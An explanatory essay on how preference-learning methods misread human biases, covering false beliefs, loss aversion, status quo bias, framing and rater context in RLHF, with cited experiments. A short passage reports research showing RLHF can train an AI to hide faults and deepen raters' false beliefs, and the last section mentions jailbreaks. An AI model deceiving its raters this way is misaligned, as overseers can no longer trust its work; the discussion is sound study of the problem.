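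They also asked people online to rate a coffee-fetching robot that could take an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a plainer mobile one, with 12 usable responses in each group. People wrongly thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, and said they cared more about it getting wet. From the ratings alone, the method that inferred beliefs also found that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, while a version that assumed correct beliefs found the opposite. This only compares two group averages, though, so random guessing would get the order right half the time.

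Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies only when the planner is unknown. Their model fixes in advance how people turn beliefs and goals into ratings, so nobody in it can be anti-rational. They concede that different combinations of beliefs and rewards can still fit the same ratings.

Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell showed in 2021 that decisions made under uncertainty can make preferences easier to learn. A surgeon who always knows whether a patient needs an operation will operate only on those who do, so a learner can't tell from her choices which mistake she considers worse. If she is unsure, and operates whenever the chance of illness is above 20%, the learner can infer that she considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless operation. But this works only if the learner knows what she believed the chance was. If patients she judged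 to have a 20% chance of illness really had a 50% chance, a learner that used the true figure would infer that she considers both mistakes equally bad.

### Raters who can't see everything

In RLHF, the people who compare an AI's answers often see only part of what it did. Suppose an AI writes two scripts to install a program. The first prints warnings, and the second has the same faults but hides the warnings. A rater who sees only the screen thinks the second works better and prefers it. If the reward model receives the scripts themselves and is trained as if the rater had seen them too, it learns that the rater values hidden warnings.

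*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al.) shows that training on such ratings can teach an AI to make its work look better than it is. The AI then has a reason to add to the rater's false beliefs.

Raters also have to guess what happens next when they compare clips that stop before the end. If a clip stops with a robot halfway up a ladder, a rater's preference depends on whether they expect it to fall. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that tries to separate raters' goals from their beliefs. In the model, a choice reflects both the reward in the clip and the rater's estimate of what comes next.

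*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in the learned reward when part of the situation is hidden. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another part is proportional to the error in the estimated beliefs about what is hidden, and it grows with the length of the task. Collecting more comparisons therefore can't bring the bound to zero if those beliefs stay wrong.

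Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that raters' beliefs affect their feedback on a sequence of steps. Shaheen and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them students. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so nothing could correct a false impression. People gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, or placing obstacles.

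Participants who read that the ground was slippery thought the edges were riskier, and those who thought so favoured routes further from the holes. Through these beliefs, the description shifted route preferences by about 0.6 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy and 0.3 on maps that looked icy. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on the type of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't remove the problem.

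The instructions also affected the feedback in ways that the measured beliefs didn't explain. Some people may have taken the text as a hint about what to do, although the researchers worded it as a description of the ground to avoid this. They didn't train a learner on the feedback, but one that correctly modeled the ground as stable would have to infer, wrongly, that people like long detours.

Letting people watch the AI work might correct some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may stop it from ever trying the action that would show them they were wrong. According to their summary, Dandekar and colleagues found in 2025 that raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the AI can do. For instance, a rater who thinks a chatbot is bad at arithmetic might mark down a correct calculation.

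### Beliefs that belong to a person's values

A woman who keeps kosher won't eat pork, and nothing she could learn about its safety or price would change that. A learner that treated her as misinformed about pork would therefore be wrong. Whether or not her beliefs about God are true, her choice expresses something she values. An assistant that treated those beliefs as mistakes when planning her meals would serve her pork whenever it was the cheapest meat.

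Religious beliefs that predict something are harder to classify. One man refuses medicine because he is sure prayer will heal him. Another refuses it because he thinks taking it would betray his faith, whether or not he recovers. Their behaviour is the same, but if they became convinced that prayer wouldn't heal them, the first would take the medicine and the second wouldn't. The first man's refusal is based on a prediction that could be wrong, and the second man's on a value.

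The patient may have both a false belief and a real preference. Some people enjoy the long consultations that homeopaths offer, or dislike drug companies, so part of his apparent preference for the pills could be real. If he accepts the trial results and keeps taking the pills, the learner should conclude that he values something about homeopathy. If he keeps taking them because he rejects the results, the learner can't conclude much, since people often hold on to beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

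Kosoy extends her approach to open questions about values. In the same exchange with Christiano, she imagines aliens who hold red cubes sacred and disagree about blue ones. If they would eventually conclude that blue cubes are sacred too, she thinks a learner should already count blue cubes as valuable to them. This treats an unsettled value like an unsettled fact. It seems reasonable if all the aliens would reach the same conclusion, but it doesn't help if half would still disagree however long they thought.

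### Which learner gets the patient right?

A noise-based learner normally assumes that people know the facts, so it infers that the patient likes homeopathic pills or wants to stay ill, and more data makes it more certain. This mistake comes from the assumption about what people know, not from the assumption of random error. Reddy and colleagues also use the Boltzmann formula, but they get good results by calculating utilities from what the user believes. A noise-based learner with a correct model of the patient's beliefs would infer the patient's preferences correctly, whereas correcting the smoker's beliefs would do little for him.

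An agency-based learner handles false beliefs better than it handles present bias, addiction or akrasia, as long as it infers beliefs and goals together. If it assumes that the patient's beliefs are correct, it wrongly infers that the patient likes the pills. The case for this approach is still theoretical, because nobody can calculate ADAM for a real patient.

Only explicit-bias learners that model beliefs have experimental support, and the experiments with people are small. These learners also need evidence or assumptions beyond the behaviour they are trying to explain, such as tasks with known goals or a fixed account of how people rate. For a false belief, the extra evidence is often easy to get. An assistant can tell the patient that the medicine cures 80% of people and the pills 5%, ask whether he believes it, and see which he takes next time.

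## Does loss aversion look like a love of the status quo?

A patient who trusts homeopathy will usually change his choice once he accepts that it doesn't work. But a man who refuses to swap his mug for a slightly nicer one may already know all the relevant facts and simply mind losing his mug more than he would enjoy gaining the other.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known model of this loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrate the idea with a $20 bet on a coin toss. In standard theory, the choice is between someone's current wealth W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. Kahneman and Tversky think people see the possible outcomes as winning $20, losing $20 or no change. People count these gains and losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo.

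Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula for the value of a change of size x:

v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −λ × x^0.88

The exponent makes each further dollar count for slightly less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and its median estimate was 2.25. The full theory also replaces probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances.

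These numbers come from 25 graduate students, who made hypothetical choices about money over three one-hour sessions. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202. When the possible loss was $150, the win had to be at least $280.

### Mugs and chocolate

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. They gave a mug to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University and let the students trade. Because chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands if owning a mug made no difference to its value. In four rounds of trading, only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and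 $2.25 after that.

The same students had just traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash. They were expected to make 11 trades in each round and made 12, 11 and 10. So they understood the rules and weren't simply reluctant to trade.

Another experiment divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers owned a mug and named a price for selling it, buyers could pay for one, and choosers chose between a mug and cash at each price. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, since both would go home with either a mug or money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

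The sellers' figure is 2.3 times the choosers', which is close to λ. But the buyers' figure is nearly the same as the choosers', so spending money on a mug barely felt like a loss. In a repeat of the experiment with 117 students, buyers offered $2.00 and choosers wanted $3.50, so some reluctance to pay appeared. A learner that applied λ to every dollar someone spends would be wrong about the first group of buyers.

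A learner that watches only owners will infer that a mug is worth about $7 to them. If an owner breaks his mug, an assistant relying on this estimate would pay $7 to replace it, though the typical student without a mug preferred $4 in cash to a mug.

Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study by Knetsch in which students could have a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate. In a class that could choose freely, 56% took the mug. In a class that already had mugs and could swap them, 89% ended up with a mug, and in a class that started with chocolate, only 10% did.

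A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 trained only on the class with mugs infers that its members prefer mugs by ln(89/11), or about 2.1 points. Trained only on the class with chocolate, it infers a preference for chocolate of about 2.2 points. If its description of an outcome includes whether the person already has the item, it can fit both classes. The best fit then has almost no preference between mugs and chocolate (0.05 points) and a bonus of 2.1 points for keeping whatever you have. It predicts that 49% of the free choosers would take the mug, which is within the margin of error of the observed share for a class of 55.

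The bonus describes the students' behaviour well, but it is odd as a value. An assistant that tried to satisfy it would stop suggesting swaps, even good ones. It could also determine what the students "prefer" by choosing what to give them first. If it delivered a grocery order with the wrong coffee, for example, it would then treat that coffee as the one the customer prefers.

### Staying put

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found a similar pull in choices that didn't involve physical objects. They gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, you inherit money from a great-uncle and choose among four investments. When the inheritance came as cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. When it was already in municipal bonds, 47% left it there, and when it was in something else, 21% moved it into the bonds. The groups were small (19 people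 in the 47% case), but most of the questions showed the same pattern.

Pooling the answers, they summarised the effect in two equations:

share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in a neutral choice

share choosing an option when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in a neutral choice

These are the shares you would get if 17% of people kept whatever was in place and the other 83% chose as if there were no status quo. A Boltzmann learner that assumes a fixed liking for the status quo needs a bonus of 0.34 points to turn an even split between two options into 58.5% for the status quo. The same bonus would raise an option's share from 10% to only 14%, while the equations give 25%. This suggests that some students kept the status quo, rather than that all of them liked it a little. The equations are rough, though, and a mixture of strongly and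 weakly attached people could produce a similar pattern.

*Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions in two pre-registered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. The bias appeared clearly in three of them, including the investment question, but not in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

People often stick with earlier choices even in important, long-lasting decisions such as choosing a health plan. In 1986, 31.0% of Harvard employees who had joined a health plan in earlier years were in the university's long-standing Blue Cross plan, compared with 9.8% of new enrollees. New staff were younger, and younger people liked the plan less, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that, among people of similar ages, those who had enrolled before 1980 were still two to four times as likely to have it. Only 3% to 4% of employees switched plans in most years. About ten times as many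 would have had to switch for earlier enrollees' choices to resemble those of new enrollees.

A learner that watched one employee renew Blue Cross every autumn would grow more certain that she preferred it. To separate preference from inertia, it would need to see what similar people chose when they had no plan yet. Even then, part of her loyalty may reflect a real preference, because Blue Cross let her keep her own doctor. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same choice of doctors became available, 466 people moved to it from the old one in a single year, so inertia didn't stop everyone from switching.

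### Refusing a good bet

Loss aversion also misleads a learner that ignores the status quo. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance to win $200 or lose $100, a bet that would earn her $50 on average. Someone with a λ of 2.25 would turn it down because the $100 loss feels like $225, which outweighs the $200 gain. Including the exponent doesn't change her decision.

Many economic models score final wealth w with the formula

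U(w) = −exp(−a × w)

where a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Under this formula, her attitude to a bet doesn't depend on how rich she is. She turns this one down if

½ exp(100a) + ½ exp(−200a) > 1

which requires a to be above about 0.0048. Now offer her an even chance of losing $145 or winning a prize of any size. However big the prize, its term can't fall below zero, so she refuses whenever ½ exp(145a) is more than 1. That is true for every a above 0.00478. The learner therefore predicts that she would turn down a billion dollars rather than risk $145.

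The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was willing to risk $150 for $280. Accepting a $150 risk even for $290 requires a coefficient below about 0.0031, which is too low to explain a refusal to risk $100 for $200. A Boltzmann learner using this formula would therefore have to treat one of the two choices as a mistake.

An assistant that used the larger coefficient would waste the woman's money. It would pay up to about $1,040 to insure her against a 1% chance of losing $2,000, when the average loss is $20.

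Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the problem isn't limited to this formula. Suppose someone refuses the $100 and $200 bet at every level of wealth, and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last. Then a dollar must be worth less than half as much to her when she is $200 richer as when she is $100 poorer, or she would sometimes accept. The value of a dollar therefore at least halves with every $300 she gains and falls to less than a thousandth after $3,000, so increasing a prize beyond a certain size adds almost nothing. In Rabin's own example, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

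*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarises a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who say this is a problem for theories that assign utility to wealth but not for theories that assign it to income. Their reply may save expected-utility theory, but a learner that assigns utility to income is measuring changes from a reference point, and it has to find out where that point is.

### How strong is loss aversion?

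Several researchers have found a λ below 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports an average of 1.31 across 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, across 33 studies of brand choice. A review of 607 estimates from 150 articles by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer (2024) found an average of about 2.

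The learner that scores wealth still mispredicts choices when λ is lower. Someone with a λ of 1.31 would risk $100 on a coin flip to win $200 but not to win $120. To fit that refusal, the learner needs a risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.0017, which implies that she would refuse to risk $420 for any sum.

Prospect theory as a whole has replicated well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original result on 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker. But most of those questions offer only gains or only losses, so they provide little evidence about how people weigh losses against gains.

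Walasek and Stewart (2015) changed λ by changing the list of bets. When the possible gains ranged up to twice the largest loss, as in many earlier experiments, people appeared loss-averse. When gains and losses covered the same range, loss aversion mostly vanished, and when the losses ranged more widely, it reversed. People seem to judge a $20 loss partly by how it ranks among the losses they have just seen. If so, a learner's estimate of λ from one set of choices may not apply to another.

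David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that researchers have mistaken inertia for loss aversion. Keeping a mug means doing nothing and swapping it means acting, so an owner who can't be bothered will look like one who fears a loss. Inertia fits the pattern in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations quite well, but it is harder to reconcile with the results for sellers and choosers, who filled in the same sort of form. Collins describes himself as sceptical of many findings in behavioural science, but in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption* he still isn't fully persuaded by Gal and Rucker's stronger claims.

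Inertia and loss aversion call for different help. Someone who can't face the paperwork would probably be glad if an assistant switched her to a better health plan, while someone who dreads losing her old plan might be upset.

### Do the owners have it wrong?

Suppose an assistant can sell a student's mug for $6. He wants $7.12 for it, but if he is like the choosers, he would have valued it at $3.12 before he owned it. The other $4 makes up for losing it. Selling leaves him $1.12 worse off if the loss would hurt him that much, and $2.88 better off if it wouldn't hurt at all.

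Kahneman and colleagues think that many such gaps between buying and selling prices, "far from being a mistake", show that people's preferences depend on their reference point. The students in their experiments kept asking high prices round after round, despite full feedback. Samuelson and Zeckhauser call the effect a bias, but they say people don't correct it once it is pointed out, as they would an arithmetic error. After the experiments, most of their students accepted that people in general behave this way but doubted that they did so themselves.

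Some evidence suggests that people overestimate the pain of losing. Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert (2006) asked people to predict how they would feel after winning or losing money in a gambling task. They expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but when they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. If that holds for mugs, some of the $4 reflects a false belief about the owner's feelings, and he might not stand by that part if he knew. The stakes were small, however, and people may predict their grief at losing a home quite accurately.

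People may also defend each refusal of a bet and still not want to refuse the whole series. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions the same bet of $200 against $100. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. His chance of ending up behind after 100 bets would be about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson thought this combination of choices irrational. He proved that anyone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the 100 bets, must also refuse the 100 bets. A learner that used the wealth formula would have got the colleague wrong, because the formula implies that anyone who refuses one of these bets will refuse 100 of them.

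Daniel Reck and Arthur Seibold treat it as an open question whether the sense of loss belongs in a person's welfare or is a bias to leave out. In Germany, their example, many people stop working at the official retirement age, as if it were a reference point. Raising that age might make people feel that they have lost something, and how bad the policy looks depends partly on whether you count that feeling. Measuring loss aversion (λ) more precisely wouldn't settle whether to count it.

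### Learners that allow for losses

Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar and Pavone (2018) developed risk-sensitive IRL, which infers how cautious a person is along with what they want. It can represent anyone from a person who cares about the average outcome to one who cares only about the worst case. In a driving game with ten participants, it matched their behaviour better than a learner that assumed they were indifferent to risk, especially when they might crash.

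Such a learner can explain why the woman refused the $200 and $100 bet without assuming that extra dollars are worth less and less to her. It could infer that she gives the worse outcome a weight of 69% instead of 50%. She would then accept an even chance of losing $145 if she could win more than $326, which is far more believable than refusing a chance to win a billion dollars.

But this kind of risk measure has no reference point, so adding $70 to every outcome should leave all the choices the same. Tversky and Kahneman tested this. In one problem, the worse outcome changed from a loss of $20 to a loss of $50, and the median student wanted the better outcome to rise by $62 to make up for it. In the other, with $70 added throughout, the worse outcome fell from a gain of $50 to a gain of $20, and the median student wanted a rise of only $29, so the steepness disappeared when no outcome was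 a loss.

Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar built a version of risk-sensitive IRL that can use value functions like the one in prospect theory, and tested it on a simulated grid. Chan and colleagues simulated loss-averse people whose reference point was fixed at zero reward. Neither approach identifies a real person's reference point, which may be what she has now, what she had last year or what her neighbour has.

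Some chatbot training also draws on prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) in 2024. It trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, whereas the usual methods need pairs of answers to compare. KTO gives each answer an implied reward, based on how much more likely the model is to produce it than the original model was, and compares this with a reference point, roughly the average implied reward of the model's answers. An S-shaped curve then turns the difference into a value, so that changes near the reference point count most, as in prospect theory. Separate weights for good and bad answers serve as λ, though developers can use them to compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

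KTO builds loss aversion into its training objective to make training work better, but it does nothing to remove the bias from the feedback. Suppose two people rate the same decent answer. One is used to an excellent chatbot and marks the answer as bad, while the other is used to a poor one and marks it as good. The raters have different reference points, but KTO takes its reference point from the model, so it treats both marks as accurate judgments of the answer. If most raters were used to the excellent chatbot, the model would learn to avoid decent answers.

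### Three learners and one mug

A learner that treats human errors as random noise misinterprets loss aversion, and its mistake depends on how it describes outcomes. If the description includes what people already have, the learner infers that they highly value the status quo. If it includes only final wealth, the learner infers that they are so averse to risk that they would refuse almost any large gamble.

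An agency-based learner has an advantage here that it didn't have with the smoker. A very short program could refuse every swap, so under Kosoy's simplicity prior the goal of keeping everything as it is gets almost no credit. A tenant who spends two years in court to stay in her flat would get a lot of credit for wanting to stay, which seems right. But someone who treasures an old mug and never has to fight for it would get no credit for wanting to keep it. The learner can also still adopt a goal such as "make money, but count losses double", which is short to describe and fits the refused bets better than "make money".

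An explicit-bias learner does best if it infers the reference point as well as λ. To do so, it needs to observe the same person as both owner and chooser, bets with and without possible losses, and both new and existing enrollees. Assuming a λ of 2.25 for everyone would also do harm. If a man isn't loss-averse and wants $7 for his mug because he loves it, the learner would estimate its value to him at about $3 and sell it for $4.

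None of these observations shows whether the owner's $4 reflects real pain. An assistant could find out by asking him how much he expects to mind selling something small, selling it with his permission, and asking a week later how much he minds.

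## What does a learner infer when the choice depends on the wording?

In a framing effect, only the frame changes, which can be the wording, the order of the options or what happens if you do nothing. The situation and the outcomes stay the same, whereas owning a mug puts someone in a different situation from never having owned it.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known example. Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. The sure programme was chosen by 72%. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would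 die, and under the gamble there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

Tversky and Kahneman think the wording moves the reference point, so that the same outcome feels like a gain to one group and a loss to the other. They found the same reversal among university staff and doctors.

### Cautious, reckless or indifferent?

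With β = 1, a Boltzmann learner trained only on the "saved" group infers that people prefer the sure programme by ln(72/28), or 0.94 points. If it is trained only on the "deaths" group, it infers that they prefer the gamble by 1.27 points. Both estimates are more than five standard errors from zero, so the learner would be confident in either conclusion.

If the learner pools the two groups at equal weight and has no record of the wording, it sees 47% taking the sure programme. The data determine only β times the gap, which is −0.12, or practically zero. The learner therefore can't tell whether the students hardly care which programme the country adopts or care but answer almost at random. Neither is a good description, since anyone who knows the wording can predict most of the answers. The 47% also depends on the mix of wordings, and the learner infers caution if more than 56% of the records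 come from the "saved" wording and a taste for risk if fewer do.

A learner that includes the wording in its description of an outcome can fit both groups' choices exactly. It infers a slight dislike of the sure programme (0.16 points), but adds 1.1 points when the wording is "saved" and subtracts 1.1 when it is "die". This is an odd thing to value, like the bonus for keeping a mug. An assistant that tried to satisfy it could gain 2.2 points by rewording the description from deaths to lives saved, without saving anyone.

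An agency-based learner finds little evidence that these choices pursue a particular outcome. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so every policy does equally well at "save as many lives as possible", and that goal scores 0 bits. Suppose a woman answers 20 such problems, 10 in each wording, and takes the sure option 7 times when the text mentions saving and twice when it mentions deaths. Scored against coin flips, "avoid risk" fits 9 of her 20 choices and gets 0.4 bits, while "seek risk" fits 11 and gets 1.3. The goal "take the sure option when the text mentions saving and the gamble when it mentions deaths" fits 15 and gets 5.6. If the learner considers only goals about outcomes, it concludes that she isn't competently pursuing any of them, which is fairly sensible.

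### Does the effect hold up?

For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), many laboratories repeated 13 effects, including the disease problem, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) puts the disease problem's effect in that project at 0.60 standard deviations, about the difference between 36% and 64%, and reports a nearly identical figure from a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. The effect in the original study was larger. In an earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 similar studies, 63% of participants took the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss.

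DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four such problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. In the standard wording, 76% of choices went to the sure option when the text described gains and 52.5% when it described losses. A learner that gave the two sets of answers equal weight would infer a mild preference for the sure option, with a gap of about 0.6 points. So the near-indifference in the 1981 data comes from two opposite effects that happened to be almost equal in size.

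A recent replication mostly failed. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 how their state should loosen its COVID rules. He found a gap of only about 5 points between the two wordings, which could easily be chance. His "saved" version said that the sure option would save 200 "of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the two options were equal on average. But most of the 11 other pandemic replications he compares found an effect at least as large as the one in the 2014 project. In his own study, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew somebody who had died of COVID, although he had expected people to choose more carefully when the subject was close to them. That group was too small for a firm conclusion.

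### Do the words carry information?

Some of the effect may not be an error. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. A reader might likewise take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. Suppose people who read the first sentence expect 250 survivors, and people who read the second expect 150. The gamble saves 200 on average, so someone who wants to save the most lives on average should take the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second. The learner would then mistake a belief for an attitude to risk, as it did with the patient who trusted homeopathy.

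The psychologist David Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly", which reduced the gap to 59% against 43%. Simmons and Nelson repeated his procedure on the blog Data Colada with about 98 people per group, compared with about 38 in Mandel's study, and still found a strong effect. DeKay's study also tested the effect of describing both the good and the bad part of each option's outcome. People then chose the sure option 75% of the time in the gain wording and 65% in the loss wording, so the gap shrank from 24 points to 10. Earlier studies had mostly found no effect with complete descriptions, but they were small.

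Kühberger argues that people routinely read more into a description than it literally states, and that framing effects are therefore a sign of adaptive thinking rather than plain irrationality. That seems right for the part of the effect that vanishes when the text is complete. The argument is harder to defend for the remaining 10 points, because participants who read DeKay's complete version knew what would happen to everyone in the scenario.

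### When there is nothing to recover

With the other errors, there was usually a reason to trust one choice over another. The smoker is calm when he books his clinic appointment, and the patient is better informed once he has read the trials. In the disease problem, both wordings are accurate, and people are in no worse a state to choose under one than the other. If a woman chose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, she would probably not stand by both choices once she noticed. But noticing the conflict wouldn't show her, or a learner, which choice to give up.

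Gaines quotes Daniel Kahneman's recollection that public-health professionals responded with "embarrassed silence" when Amos Tversky confronted them with this inconsistency. They may have had no preference between the programmes until somebody asked, in which case the question helped create the preference they expressed.

A neutral wording might reveal the real preference, but it isn't clear what a neutral wording would be. Gaines had a third group read a version that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved. If this version were a neutral midpoint, its results should have fallen between those of the other two groups, but the third group chose the sure option slightly more often than either. DeKay's complete versions still had to say either that 400 people would die or that they would "not be saved", and that difference changed some people's choices.

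Not every framing effect is like this. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 people to make two decisions together. They could have a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, although it is better by $10 whatever happens:

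| Combination | 25% of the time | 75% of the time | Chosen as two decisions | Chosen as one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
| Risky gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

When 86 other people saw the combinations already added up, all chose the better one. A learner trained on the separate decisions would infer that most people prefer to have $10 less. Here there is a preference to recover, because adding up the outcomes shows people something they had missed.

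### Doing nothing as a frame

A default is the option you get if you do nothing, and it works as a frame when it doesn't change the available options. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that switched from requiring new employees to sign up for its pension plan to enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. None of the plan's economic features changed, they note, but participation rose sharply. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution rate and funds, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

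The default rate was 3% of salary, and the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary. An employee who earned $40,000 and stayed at 3% had $1,200 more to spend each year than if she had contributed 6%, but gave up $1,800 in her pension. A learner that ignored the default would infer that she preferred $1,200 now to $1,800 later, when she may never have looked at the form.

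Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, used data from the same company to work out what employees wanted. Their method needs only one choice per person, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
- Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with their preferences, for example because chance decides it.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames really prefers that option.
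- The frame pushes everybody it affects in the same direction.

If these hold, someone who signs up when the default is to stay out would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment, so she prefers the plan. Someone who opts out of automatic enrolment prefers to be out. Among people whose choice doesn't depend on the frame, the share who prefer the plan is

Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

where Y₀ is the share who join when they have to sign up and Y₁ is the share who stay in when enrolment is automatic. At the company, Y₀ was 49.1% and Y₁ was 85.9%. So 49.1% + 14.1% = 63.2% of employees would have chosen the same way under either default, and 49.1/63.2, or 77.7%, of them preferred the plan.

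The same formula applies to the disease problem, where the "saved" wording favours the sure programme. The consistent share is 22% + 28% = 50%, and 22/50, or 44%, of those people prefer the sure programme. With about 150 students per group, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so either programme could have a slight majority. The method cannot determine what the other half of the students prefer without a further assumption.

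Goldin and Reck try several such assumptions for the pension plan:

| Assumption about employees whose choice depends on the default | Share of all employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 49% to 86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same age, pay, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow the default because too little is at stake for them to override it | 69% |

The fourth assumption fails if some people also do the opposite of whatever the default suggests. In that case, the data show only that at least 35% prefer the plan. Goldin and Reck think a majority probably prefer it. They also accept that someone might reasonably consider only the consistent employees, on the view that the others have no preference that ought to count.

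The third assumption is the most worrying for a value learner. Nora, who takes 6 points today over 10 tomorrow, might stay out of a pension plan under either default, and the method would record this as a real preference for not saving. Goldin and Reck give a similar example and say their method removes only mistakes caused by the frame they observe. The first assumption could also fail, because Madrian and Shea think some employees took the default as investment advice. Goldin and Reck reply that employees who had joined under the old rules might have moved to the new default rate if they had seen it as advice, but they didn't.

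A learner can do better if it can also vary how easily people act on their preferences. In Goldin and Reck's made-up example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when it has to ask permission, and 65% do when it can use the data unless they refuse. So 75% are consistent, meaning they choose the same way under both wordings, and 53% of those are willing to share. If making the choice easier changes the two figures to 45% and 50%, then 95% are consistent. Only a quarter of the 20% who have become consistent want to share, and between 45% and 50% of all customers do. A learner that had extended the original 53% to everyone would have wrongly concluded that most customers want to share.

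### Frames in chatbot training

People who compare a chatbot's answers also see them presented in a particular way. One answer comes first, one may be longer or sound more certain, and people judge them by a particular question in the developer's instructions.

Order is the easiest of these to handle. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of raters pick whichever answer comes first, while 70% of the others prefer answer A. A then gets 76% of the votes when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. Showing the answers in random order gives 66%, which correctly favors A but understates the preference. Goldin and Reck's formula recovers the 70% by using only the votes each answer gets when it comes second, which are 56% for A and 24% for B, so 56/(56 + 24) = 0.7. If the developer always put A first, or didn't record the order, the learner couldn't make this correction.

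Showing answers in random order doesn't help with length or confidence, because these are part of the answers. If hurried raters treat length as a sign of quality, the reward model can learn to give points for length, just as the earlier learner gave points for the word "saved". To detect this, a developer could ask raters to compare an answer with a padded version of itself. But a longer answer may really explain more, so preferring it isn't always an error. "The battery lasts nine hours" is more useful than "it probably lasts nine hours" if the chatbot is right more often when it sounds certain. If it isn't, raters who reward the confident version are acting on a false belief about the chatbot.

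*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't given to the reward model. One of its examples is the question that raters answered. In a public set of chatbot comparisons, half the ratings were about which answer was more helpful and honest, and half were about which was less harmful. These questions differ in substance as well as wording, but a reward model trained on all the ratings together isn't given the question behind each one.

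Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for the model trained on both. However, the harmlessness model agreed with raters about helpfulness only about as often as a coin flip would.

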